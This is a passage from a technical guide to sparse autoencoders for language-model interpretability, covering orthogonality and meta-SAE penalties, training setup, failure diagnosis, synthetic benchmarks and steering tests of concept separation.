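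*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalizes high cosine similarity between decoder directions to reduce absorption and the merging of independent concepts into one latent. Levinson describes the method as comparing directions only within chunks of the decoder. If the chunks have a fixed size, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the dictionary size, which is consistent with the paper's claim of linear scaling. If training also redraws the chunks at random, it eventually compares every pair of directions.

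The penalty helps in the absorption example because the merged solution's directions, g and (g + s)/√2, have a cosine of 0.71, while the separated directions have a cosine of 0. The penalty causes problems when the true directions of two concepts are not orthogonal.

### Two related concepts with a cosine of 0.5

Suppose a model represents "cat" and "dog" by directions a and b of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart. Each input contains one of the two animals. An SAE with the true directions needs one active latent per input and makes no error. A strict orthogonality penalty excludes this solution and leaves the following options:

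| Decoder directions | Code for a cat | Code for a dog | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True directions a and b | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| a kept, b turned by 30° | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 |
| Both turned outwards by 15° | (0.97, 0.26) | (0.26, 0.97) | 0 |
| Both turned by 15°, one active latent | (0.97, 0) | (0, 0.97) | 0.07 |

In the second row, the directions are perfectly distinct, but the cat latent fires at half strength on every dog. Setting the dog latent to zero on a dog would therefore leave half of the cat direction in the activation. In the last row, each latent is selective, but neither latent's direction matches that of its concept, so steering with either one would add a direction that the model never uses for that animal.

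A wider SAE can instead learn an "animal" latent and two residual latents, all orthogonal, because a and b have the same geometry as two children in the family model with α = 1. Each animal then activates two latents instead of one, and the dog latent represents only what distinguishes dogs from other animals. This division is useful if the model the SAE is trained on represents animals as a concept, and artificial if it doesn't.

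A softer penalty turns the directions only part of the way, but it acts unevenly. Let each concept occur in a share p of the inputs, with one active latent, and add λ times the squared cosine to the squared error. If each direction turns outwards by φ, the loss is

2p sin²φ + λ cos²(60° + 2φ)

At λ = p, the best φ is 10 degrees, and the cosine between the directions falls from 0.5 to 0.17. If the concepts are five times rarer and λ stays the same, the best φ is almost 14 degrees. Distorting a direction raises the reconstruction loss in proportion to how often its concept occurs, but the penalty is the same for every pair, so the directions of rare related concepts are distorted most.

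A penalty that depends only on the directions cannot distinguish this case from absorption. If the activation for "short" is g + √3 s, its direction also has a cosine of 0.5 with g. We can describe "short" as a word that contains the general concept g, or as a separate concept whose direction happens to overlap with g. If s never occurs without g, both descriptions fit the same activations, and only an intervention can show which one matches how the model uses them.

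*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a penalty that pushes the encoder weights of each top-level latent to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of the others. This penalty would not change the cat and dog directions, a and b. The encoder weights (a − 0.5b)/0.75 give exactly 1 on a cat and 0 on a dog, even though the decoder directions remain 60 degrees apart. The penalty also greatly reduced the number of dead latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) relaxes orthogonality in a different way. Its encoder picks one latent at a time and subtracts that latent's contribution before choosing the next. This favours orthogonality between a parent and its children but allows siblings to overlap.

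### MetaSAEs

Pairwise similarity also misses overlap among more than two directions. To detect it, Bussmann and colleagues trained a small second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the main SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from about four directions of its own. It explained 55% of the variance among the directions of a BatchTopK SAE but only 42% for a Matryoshka SAE, so the Matryoshka SAE's latents have less in common.

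Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns this diagnosis into a training loss. If d̂_i is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction d_i, and the main SAE has n latents, then

p_i = exp(−‖d_i − d̂_i‖² / σ²)

L = L_SAE + λ₂ (1/n) Σ_i p_i

where L_SAE is the ordinary loss of the main SAE. The penalty p_i is 1 when the meta-SAE rebuilds a direction perfectly and falls as the error grows. Training alternates between ten steps on the main SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps on the meta-SAE. Each direction thus moves away from its current reconstruction, and the meta-SAE then adapts.

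The decoder directions should have a fixed length. Otherwise the main SAE can lower the penalty by lengthening them, since doubling every length quadruples the error even if the reconstruction is equally good. With length 1 and σ² = 1, the penalty is still 0.37 when the meta-SAE captures nothing of a direction, although Levinson's explanation suggests it would be close to 0. With σ² = 0.3, it would be 0.04.

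Levinson trained SAEs with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64 on GPT-2 large, using a meta-SAE with 1,800 latents. The main measure was φ, the correlation between two latents' firing, averaged in absolute value over all pairs. These are the changes from an ordinary SAE at σ² = 1:

| λ₂ | Mean absolute φ | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

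The strongest penalty made co-occurrence worse at all three values of σ², which contradicts the paper's remark that the effect grows steadily with λ₂. At the best setting, inserting the reconstructions raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. Levinson doesn't report training times. Running the meta-SAE over all 20,480 directions takes about as much arithmetic as running the main SAE on 1,800 activations, so the relative increase in computation depends on the batch size.

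The 7.5% improvement depends heavily on the baseline. The ordinary SAE in the comparison had a mean of 2.27 × 10⁻³, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged 2.15 × 10⁻³ and varied very little. Against that average, the improvement is about 2%, and the other eight settings show none. A difference in the evaluation may explain the discrepancy, but the effect is less certain than the extremely small p-value suggests.

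Lower co-occurrence also doesn't necessarily mean better separation, because absorption lowers it too. If g occurs in 25% of inputs and s in a fifth of those, two separate latents have a φ of 0.40. After absorption, the two latents never fire together, and φ drops to −0.11. Without absorption rates, which Levinson doesn't report, we can't tell whether a lower φ comes from better latents or from absorption.

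Automatic descriptions of the latents provide independent evidence. A language model used each description to tell real examples from altered ones. A score of 0 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect accuracy. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and 51.6% of matched latents improved. In one case, a latent for the word "too" split into one for "too hot" and another for "me too", but both scored lower than the original (0.68 and 0.17, against 0.73). On Gemma 2 9B, where training had not fully converged, the best setting improved the description scores by 8.6%, but the effects on co-occurrence were small and mixed.

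The penalty has the same weakness as pairwise orthogonality, in a milder form. For "cat" and "dog", a meta-latent for "animal" would reconstruct half of each direction, which raises the penalty at σ² = 1 from 0.37 to 0.61. The loss then pushes both directions away from "animal", which the two concepts do have in common. Levinson suggests the same explanation for the failure at λ₂ = 1.

### Penalizing the values that TopK discards

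TopK sets most latents to zero, but it doesn't control their values before that step. A latent can come close to being selected on many unrelated images without any cost. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, therefore add one of two penalties on the values a before selection, averaged over the batch:

R₁ = ‖μ ⊙ (a − z)‖₁

R₂ = ‖μ ⊙ a‖₁ / ‖μ ⊙ a‖₂

Here z is the code after selection, and the mask μ leaves out latents that no input in the batch selected. R₁ shrinks only the discarded values. R₂ concentrates the code on fewer latents, and its square measures the effective number of active latents. This number is 4 for the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and 3 for (3, 1, 1, 1). Both penalties use values that the encoder already computes, so they add little computation. The mask is needed to limit dead latents. For CLIP on the Open Images dataset at k = 32, removing it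 raised the number of dead latents under R₁ from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

Jacquier and colleagues tested three vision models on two image collections with three values of k. They chose the strength of R₁ or R₂ that gave the highest MonoSemanticity score without worsening reconstruction on validation data. The score measures how similar a latent's images are. R₁ raised the mean score in all 18 settings. R₂ raised it in 16, but for SigLIP2 on ImageNet at k = 32 and 64, the mean fell by at most about 0.001. Explained variance improved or stayed within about 0.002 of the baseline.

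The gains varied widely. On ImageNet at k = 32, R₁ raised the score from 0.346 to 0.474 for a supervised vision transformer, but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for SigLIP2. Jacquier and colleagues computed the similarities with the same model that supplied the activations, so the score is a less independent test. But class labels also support the result. The share of a latent's images that belonged to its most common class rose from 24% to 38% for the vision transformer and from 22% to 28% for CLIP. These results show that latents became more selective, but they don't show that duplication between latents fell, because neither penalty compares latents with one another.

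### Reweighting the reconstruction loss

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the dictionary unconstrained and change which errors count. They multiply the error in each entry i of the activation by a weight γ_i before squaring it:

L = E‖Γ(x − x̂)‖², with γ_i = s_i^α

Γ is the diagonal matrix of the weights, s_i is the variance of entry i, and α is a tunable exponent. In this theory, an SAE recovers concepts exactly only when they are extremely rare, because concepts that share an entry interfere. The weights should therefore be smaller for entries that several concepts share.

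On Pythia-160M with α = 1, automatic descriptions predicted firing better in all 12 layers, by 3.8 percentage points on average. With α = 0.5 the average gain was 1.4 points, and two layers got slightly worse. The extra computation is negligible, and on synthetic data the ordinary reconstruction error hardly changed.

Variance is a questionable guide to which entries are shared. If four independent concepts of equal strength share an entry, its variance is four times that of an entry with one such concept, so the shared entry gets the larger weight. Zehavi and colleagues describe a bias towards large concepts, which this rule strengthens. At α = 1, if one entry has ten times the variance of another, its squared error counts 100 times as much. An SAE trained this way may have latents that are easier to describe partly because it has stopped representing small concepts, and an average score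 over the remaining latents would not show that those concepts are missing.

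## Setting up the training run and diagnosing failures

A separation loss adds settings that an ordinary SAE doesn't have: a weight, often a temperature, a starting point in training, and a rule for filling batches. A poor choice of any of them can hide a real gain or produce a false one. The safest approach is to train a baseline, split the data, design the batches and choose a schedule before searching for the weight.

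### Train the baseline first

The baseline is an ordinary SAE trained on the same activations in the same order, with the same width, learning rate and number of steps. The L0 that the two SAEs actually reach also has to match. With an L1 penalty, adding a separation loss usually changes L0 even if λ stays the same, so λ needs adjusting until the two L0s match. With TopK, both SAEs need the same k in training and evaluation. Jacquier and colleagues found that an ordinary TopK SAE reconstructs worse when it keeps more latents at evaluation than in training, while reconstruction hardly changed for SAEs with either of their penalties. A comparison at a larger k would therefore unfairly favor the penalties.

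One study ran every configuration with three random seeds and used the same seeds for the baseline. The standard deviation of explained variance across seeds was at most 0.005 and usually 0.001 or less, which helps in judging whether a difference between configurations is large enough to discuss. Sharing a seed also gives each latent the same starting weights in both runs, so a single latent can be compared between them. For example, latent 4671 represented the same concept in both runs, while its MonoSemanticity score rose from 0.528 to 0.865.

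If the separation loss starts only after ordinary training, a fair comparison trains the baseline for the same number of extra steps. Yang and colleagues did not control for training length in their AlignSAE ablation. They trained for 600 epochs with the unlabelled first stage and 500 without it, so longer training may explain part of the difference in reconstruction.

Another option is to tune every method separately. Zehavi and colleagues did this, choosing one width for the ordinary SAE and another for the contrastive SAE. This compares the finished methods fairly, but we can't attribute the difference between them to the loss alone.

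A control run that uses the same separation loss with shuffled labels or pairs is also worth doing. Any gain that still appears in this run comes from a side effect, such as latents firing less often.

### Keep all versions of a source together

The data must be divided into three parts, one for training, one for choosing the weight, and one for a single final test. Paraphrases, translations and excerpts of one text must all go into the same part. Suppose instead that each source has four versions and a random 80% of all versions go to training. The probability that a test text has at least one other version in training is then 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%, and a latent that has memorized the source will appear to have learned the concept. The same problem arises with tokens from one document and patches from one image.

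A split by source still leaves the same formats in the training and test sets, so some formats should appear only in the test set. Yang and colleagues trained on two wordings per relation, such as "Where was X born?", and tested on two others, such as "What is X's birth city?". All the people appeared in training, so this tests new wordings but not new people. If the concept is a person, that person must appear in training, but one can still hold out some of the original texts about them, along with all paraphrases of those texts.

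### Give every anchor positives and hard negatives

Random batches often leave a contrastive loss without the pairs it needs. Take a batch of 32 inputs from 20 equally frequent concepts, with one concept per input. For any one concept,

P(no examples) = 0.95³² ≈ 0.194

P(exactly one) = 32 × 0.05 × 0.95³¹ ≈ 0.326

P(at least two) ≈ 1 − 0.194 − 0.326 = 0.480

When a batch of 32 inputs is drawn uniformly at random from 20 concepts, an average of 9.6 concepts have at least two examples, 6.5 have one and 3.9 have none. An input that is the only example of its concept has no positive to pair with. Zehavi and colleagues drop such anchors from the loss, which here would waste about a fifth of the batch. The average number of concepts with at least two examples rises to 16.7 with 64 inputs and 19.8 with 128.

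Drawing the concepts first, then inputs for each, takes less compute. Choosing 8 concepts and 4 inputs for each gives every anchor 3 positives and 28 negatives. The four inputs should come from different sources, because otherwise the autoencoder can lower the loss by matching a shared name or sentence. Balanced batches also overrepresent rare concepts. Using them only for the separation loss, and ordinary random activations for the reconstruction loss, avoids distorting the rest of the dictionary.

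The make-up of the batch also sets the lowest value that InfoNCE can reach. With p positives and n negatives per anchor, Zehavi and colleagues derive a minimum of

log(1 + (n/p) e^(−1/τ))

At τ = 0.5, this is 0.82 for 8 concepts with 4 inputs each and 1.62 for 16 concepts with 2 inputs each. A lower loss after changing the batch design may therefore not mean that the autoencoder separates concepts any better.

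Hard negatives resemble the anchor in everything except the concept, for example in length, format and topic. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun et al., 2021) gives a theoretical reason to use them. It proves, for idealized data and very many negatives, that if an anchor, its positive and its negatives all share certain features, every encoder that minimizes InfoNCE ignores those features. So if the negatives are as long as the anchor, the loss doesn't reward encoding length. But if the anchor is an author's biography and all its negatives are biographies too, the loss also pushes "biography" out of the code. An SAE's reconstruction loss counteracts this, but it is still a good reason to mix hard negatives with random ones.

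### Choose when the loss starts

Joint training is the simplest choice for a new SAE, preferably after a short warm-up so that the latents represent something before the extra loss term is added. Jacquier and colleagues added their penalties after 10 of 50 epochs.

A later supervised stage makes sense when a good SAE already exists. Yang and colleagues recommend it for new SAEs too, arguing that training with all terms from the start can make the match between slots and concepts unstable. Their ablation doesn't support this, because the first stage improved only the dictionary outside those slots. The first stage includes the sparsity term according to their main text, but not according to their appendix. Including it is safer, because a dense dictionary would have to reorganize at the same time as the labels are introduced. The risk of a later stage is that the existing latents already reconstruct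 the concept, so a new slot's decoder direction has nothing to add.

Separate blocks are the best choice when reconstruction and separation conflict directly, as they do in SCALPEL. They add another setting, the size of the separation block, which Bhalla and colleagues set to 20% of the latents. Reducing the block to 10% lowered the share of latents that ever fired by 7 percentage points, while increasing the block to 50% changed that share by only 1 point.

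### Set the weight

A weight from another paper is a poor guide to the best weight for a new run. Across the 18 settings that Jacquier and colleagues tested, the best weight varied 12-fold for R₁ (from 0.00008 to 0.001) and 100-fold for R₂ (from 0.0002 to 0.02).

Gradient sizes give a better starting point for the separation loss weight. After the warm-up, one can compute two gradients with respect to the encoder weights over about 20 batches, one for the reconstruction loss and one for the unweighted separation loss. If their average lengths are 2 and 40, a weight of 0.05 makes the two terms equally strong, and the sweep should extend down to 0.005 or lower. Measuring at the end of baseline training would be misleading because the reconstruction gradient is small by then, which makes almost any weight seem too large.

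The temperature changes this balance. It follows from the formulas of Robinson and colleagues that the gradient with respect to a positive's code has length (1 − P)/τ, where P is the softmax probability of the positive. If one positive and two negatives are equally similar to the anchor, P is 1/3, and the length is 6.7 at τ = 0.1 but only 1.3 at τ = 0.5. Once the similarities are 0.9 for the positive and 0.6 and 0.2 for the negatives, the length is 0.48 at τ = 0.1 and 0.89 at τ = 0.5, so the higher temperature now gives the longer gradient. Anyone who changes the temperature therefore has to repeat the sweep.

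The setting to choose from the sweep is the one that most improves separation on validation data while keeping reconstruction on par with the baseline. Jacquier and colleagues used this rule. They made their selection without class labels, so the rise in class purity was an independent check.

Here is a sweep with invented numbers. Each row is an average over three seeds, and explained variance differs by about 0.002 between seeds.

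| Weight | Variance explained | F1 of the best latent | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.780 | 0.52 | 3% |
| 0.0015 | 0.781 | 0.55 | 3% |
| 0.005 | 0.779 | 0.63 | 4% |
| 0.015 | 0.778 | 0.69 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.74 | 11% |
| 0.15 | 0.662 | 0.71 | 34% |

If "on par" means within 0.002 of the baseline, the rule selects a weight of 0.015. If it means no lower than the baseline, the rule selects 0.0015, and most of the gain is lost because of differences no larger than the noise. The tolerance therefore has to be fixed before the sweep. A weight of 0.05 has the best F1, but it raises the unexplained variance from 22.0% to 24.9%. If the best permitted weight had been the largest one tried, the sweep should have continued to larger weights.

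### What published sweeps and ablations found

The published comparisons vary different things:

| Setting | Work | Values compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Jacquier and colleagues | A search for each model, dataset and k | On Open Images at k = 64, smooth curves with gains over a broad range |
| Weight | Levinson | 0.1, 0.3, 1 | Co-occurrence −3.8%, −7.5%, +2.8%; reconstruction error +3.5%, +9.3%, +19.6% |
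| Weight | Mencattini and colleagues, Spatial-SAE | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | Relative F1 rose twice, then collapsed; explained variance fell at every step |
| Weight, temperature and batch size | Zehavi and colleagues | 0.0001 to 1; 0.1 or 0.5; 64 to 512 tokens | Best for the one-block SAE on Qwen: 0.03, 0.1 and 256 |
| Schedule | Yang and colleagues | With or without an unlabelled first stage | Reconstruction error 0.026 or 0.041; held-out accuracy 0.95 or 0.97 |
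| Positives | Bhalla and colleagues | Previous token, or one of the previous 24 | The wider choice helped context, hurt syntax and left 5 points fewer live latents |
| Negatives | Bhalla and colleagues | Contrastive loss, or squared difference without negatives | Without negatives, semantics and context got worse, with 6 points more live latents |
| Temperature | Robinson and colleagues | Low to high, on images | Low values helped shape and texture, high values helped colour |

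Only the first three rows show the effect of the weight alone. Zehavi and colleagues changed many settings at once, and their search stopped 18 of the 25 trials early for the one-block SAE on Qwen, so their best combination doesn't show which setting mattered. Yang and colleagues deliberately did no tuning beyond basic checks, and Bhalla and colleagues used a weight of 1 for all Temporal SAEs. The evidence on batch make-up is the thinnest because it covers which tokens count as matches, not how many positives or negatives an anchor should have.

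Applied strictly, the rule of Jacquier and colleagues would reject every weight in the rows for Levinson and Spatial-SAE. The rule works well for their own penalties, especially R₁, which acts only on values that TopK discards anyway. But many other separation losses necessarily make reconstruction somewhat worse. For those, it is better to decide in advance how much worse reconstruction may get, and to add a second baseline, an ordinary SAE with a lower L0 that reconstructs equally badly. If this SAE separates concepts just as well, the separation loss has no advantage over a smaller k.

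### Failures, signs and remedies

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Codes collapse to one latent per class | The SAE explains much less variation within classes than the baseline | Lower the weight, or apply the loss to one block |
| Dead latents multiply | More latents than in the baseline never fire on test data | Exempt latents that are inactive in the whole batch; start the loss later |
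| A shortcut such as length or format satisfies the loss | The latent fails on new formats or on negatives of equal length | Match length and format across positives and negatives |
| The encoder separates, but decoder directions stay mixed | The latent detects the concept, but setting it to zero barely changes the reconstruction | Penalize correlation between the slot and the free latents |
| Latents shrink or grow | Latent values and decoder lengths drift in opposite directions | Fix decoder lengths at 1; use cosine similarities or correlations |
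| Unlabelled concepts get worse | The best latents for concepts outside the loss lose F1 | Add free latents, lower the weight, or include random negatives |

#### Collapse

InfoNCE directly rewards collapse, because reaching its minimum requires all examples of a class to share one code direction. Collapse is harmless in a single slot that only marks the class, but it is a failure when the latents for finer distinctions disappear.

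Overall explained variance can obscure a drop in how well the SAE reconstructs variation within classes. Suppose the differences between class averages account for 60% of the variance and the SAE captures them fully. If the share it explains within classes falls from 70% to 50%, the total falls only from 88% to 80%. Subtracting each class's average activation before measuring explained variance makes the full drop visible.

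#### Dead latents

A latent that no input in the batch selects gets no gradient from reconstruction, so a penalty on its value can only push it down. Jacquier and colleagues therefore mask such latents. The sparsity term can also kill latents, and in preliminary runs of AlignSAE, Yang and colleagues found that weights above 0.01 killed too many. A contrastive loss doesn't necessarily kill latents. On Gemma, 78% of latents were alive in the Temporal SAE, which uses a contrastive loss, compared with 76% in the Matryoshka SAE and 66% in the BatchTopK SAE.

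#### Shortcuts

Robinson and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for idealized data, an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss whether or not it represents a particular feature. Shortcuts are therefore not simply a result of poor optimization. They also trained 33 image encoders on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture, probably because colour alone distinguished many of the pictures. Lower temperatures and harder negatives reduced errors on shape and texture but increased them on colour.

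To discourage shortcuts, Robinson and colleagues move the positive's code away from the anchor and the negatives' codes towards it before computing the loss. This removes part of what currently distinguishes the positive from the negatives, so the encoder has to find other differences. They train on the average of this loss and the ordinary one. Their encoders had no decoder, whereas an SAE also has a reconstruction loss, which should preserve some of what a shortcut ignores. It may not preserve everything. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding an autoencoder protected some features and harmed others.

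Text datasets contain equally easy shortcuts. Bhalla and colleagues found that in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where people chose between two answers, the rejected answers were longer. A slot trained to detect rejected answers could lower its loss just by detecting length. For a similar reason, Zehavi and colleagues made each author they wanted the model to forget a separate concept. If they had grouped these authors into one concept, training would have favoured latents for the dataset's question-and-answer format.

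Before training, fit a simple classifier that uses only length, punctuation and layout. If it predicts the concept well, a latent can also predict the concept from those features alone. After training, compare the latent's F1 on all test inputs with its F1 on a subset in which inputs with and without the concept have the same lengths.

#### Mixed decoder directions

A contrastive loss on codes gives no gradient to the directions of the decoder vectors. In SCALPEL it affects only their lengths. Only the reconstruction loss trains the directions, so other latents may still reconstruct the concept, as probably happened in AlignSAE without its orthogonality term. One can check for this by setting the concept's slot to zero on inputs that contain the concept and measuring how much the reconstruction error rises. A small rise means that the slot contributes little to the reconstruction, but finding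 out how the model uses that contribution requires an intervention.

#### Shrinking and growing latents

Fixing decoder directions at length 1 prevents the SAE from shrinking latent values and lengthening the directions to compensate, but training can still shrink the values and make reconstruction worse. To test for this, one can compute the scale factor that best fits the centred reconstructions to the centred activations. If it is clearly above 1, and higher than for the baseline, the latents have shrunk.

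Covariance penalties shrink activations even when the latents are already independent. In a batch of 64, the size Yang and colleagues used, two independent latents will by chance have a squared sample covariance of about 1/64 of the product of their variances. AlignSAE sums this noise over 60,000 pairs of slots and free latents, and shrinking the activations lowers the total. Dividing each covariance by the two latents' standard deviations turns it into a correlation and removes the incentive to shrink.

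An L1 penalty on the selected latents has a similar effect. When Jacquier and colleagues extended R₁ from the discarded values to all values, explained variance fell much faster as the penalty's weight increased, and the best MonoSemanticity score was lower.

#### Damage to unlabelled concepts

The separation loss can fall while latents for concepts outside the loss get worse, just as a lower loss went with more errors on shape and texture in the image experiments. We can check for this by setting aside, before training, a panel of labelled concepts that never enter the loss, including some closely related to the target and some that are rare. For each concept, we then find the best latent in each of the two SAEs on validation data and compare their F1 on test data. The individual scores matter as well as the average, because a large drop in F1 on a few rare concepts barely changes the mean.

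## Testing whether the separation is real

A training run can avoid all of these failures and still not separate the concepts. The best latent may detect something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. It may appear in one run and not in the next, or changing it may affect the model's output in ways that have little to do with the concept. A dictionary with random directions might score just as well. Each possibility needs its own test. Tests on synthetic data come first below because they take the least work, but they can only show that a method fails. Any claim about a real model depends on interventions and baselines.

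### Known ground truth

Nobody knows all the concepts in a real model, but in synthetic activations the experimenter chooses them. *SynthSAEBench* builds activations with 768 entries from 16,384 concept directions, about 34 of which are present in each activation. Of these concepts, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, where a child concept occurs only when its parent does, and siblings never occur together. The concepts also have weak random correlations, so the data contain the conditions for both absorption and hedging. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

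The benchmark matches each latent with the concept whose direction is closest to its decoder direction, and measures how well the latent detects that concept. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contain the information and the SAEs fail to isolate it. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because their threshold was tuned for each concept, while a latent counted as firing at any value above zero. But averaging F1 over latents is lenient to the SAEs, because it leaves out concepts that have no matching latent, and at least three quarters of the concepts can't have their own latent in an SAE of this width.

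Reconstruction was a poor guide to these results. SAEs that pick one latent at a time explained the most variance but matched the concepts poorly. As the concept directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more variance while their F1 fell.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found an even larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. The test used 3,200 independent concepts, and each SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. A concept counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with a decoder direction was above 0.8. When all concepts were equally frequent, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 concepts, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts. With more realistic differences in frequency, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK,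 JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them frequent ones.

These percentages do not apply to language models, because the activations had only 100 entries and the concept directions were therefore extremely crowded. With 100 entries, the cosine between a random direction and its nearest neighbour would average about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that the average would also be about 0.15 for a billion concepts in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

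Even the ranking of methods depends on the settings. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, where TopK matched the true directions best and Matryoshka worst. Matryoshka SAEs came first in the benchmark's own runs, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery.

A failure on synthetic data is more informative than a success, because synthetic concepts are linear directions by construction, and nobody knows how strongly a real model's concepts overlap or how often they occur together. TopK SAEs recovered synthetic concepts almost perfectly, but on Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with random parts stayed competitive with fully trained ones.

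*SynthSAEBench* also draws every activation independently, so it can't be used to test a temporal loss, which needs neighbouring tokens. It can be used to test a contrastive loss by sampling pairs that share a chosen concept, but these pairs are easier than real ones because they share only what the experimenter chooses, while real paraphrases also share a topic, a length and many words. No model processes the activations further, so the benchmark can't show how an intervention would change a model's output.

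### New data, hidden concepts and new seeds

Splitting the data by source guards against memorized texts, but choosing the latent also requires a split, because the best of many latents can score well by chance. Suppose that 65,536 unrelated latents each fire at random on half of 100 texts, and that 50 of the texts contain the concept. A typical latent classifies about 50 texts correctly, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best one classifies about 71 correctly. The latent therefore has to be chosen on validation data and scored on test data.

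Test sets for rare concepts have to be chosen deliberately. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has less than a 10% chance of including any token on which the latent fires. Adding texts about Socrates would make the latent look like a perfect Socrates detector, unless the negatives included mentions of Los Angeles, which would show that it is polysemantic.

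If a paper claims that its loss improves separation in general, separation also has to improve for concepts left out of the loss. With 20 labelled concepts, one can train on 10, test on the other 10, and then swap the two halves.

Retraining an SAE with a new seed tests whether it finds the same latents again. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds learned substantially different latents. In their own experiments, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues varied the amount of data, training SAEs on 5 to 50 million activations and pairing the latents of each one to one with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. A strict match required closely similar directions in both encoder and decoder. For BatchTopK SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents had a strict match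 at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million.

This difference barely showed up in most functional tests. With 5 million activations, the SAEs came close to the reference in reconstruction and in how well a single latent detected a concept, and they often did better on absorption. So two SAEs can both pass these tests while sharing almost no latents.

A low overall match rate is not necessarily a problem for one target concept. Ghosh and colleagues cite another study in which the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and lay in subspaces that recurred from run to run. Different runs may therefore divide the same space differently. A claim about one concept depends on whether its latent recurs with a similar decoder direction and F1. Concept slots keep their position across runs, so you only have to compare their directions.

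A latent can also be reproducible without separating the concepts. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same dictionary if, among other conditions, every solution with the lowest expected loss has the same directions. But those directions may merge concepts, as in the absorption example, where the merged directions have a lower loss than the separated ones, so every seed should find them.

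### Intervention

To find out what the model does with a latent, one has to change the latent while the model runs and measure the effect on the target concept and several others. Correlations between latents and labels can't show this.

#### Steering four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran such a test on four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for all four concepts. They also used oversampling to correlate pairs of values, such as science and positive sentiment, at strengths from weak to complete.

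They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs and the sparse shift autoencoder, which encodes differences between paired inputs. They compared these with linear probes, neurons, a random SAE and public SAEs. The probes were clearly best at detection until the correlation reached 0.9, usually followed by sparse shift autoencoders and TopK SAEs.

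The correlational scores looked encouraging. Most latents carried information about only one concept, and a simple classifier could recover every concept from the code. But concepts tended to be split across latents, since a probe's accuracy generally kept rising until it used about ten of them. Mueller and colleagues therefore predicted that steering a single latent might be too weak but would have few side effects.

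For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", the researchers took the latent that correlated with it most strongly, set it to five times its highest training activation, and added back the SAE's original reconstruction error so that this error could not distort the result. Probes on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every value changed. The target's log-odds usually rose as intended, but those of many unrelated values changed too.

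Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. These are the averages, with the best latent in brackets:

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
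| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A score of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to 3.4 times the intended effect. But this total covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is 0.4 to 0.5 times the intended effect. For TopK on Pythia at low correlation, the average is about 0.15 times. Stronger correlations in the training data did not consistently lower the score, so they can't be the main cause of the side effects.

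Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. Mueller and colleagues conclude that two latents can act without interacting and still each affect several concepts. Penalizing similar decoder directions therefore would not guarantee selective effects, even if it made the directions perfectly orthogonal.

Several details of the design may exaggerate the side effects. The selectivity scores were measured only at five times the latent's highest training value, which is far outside its normal range. A probe can also respond to a direction that never affects the text the model writes, so the side effects might be smaller there. The latents that best detect a concept are often not the ones that best control it. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the two groups barely overlap, and they also tried choosing latents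 by their influence on the output.

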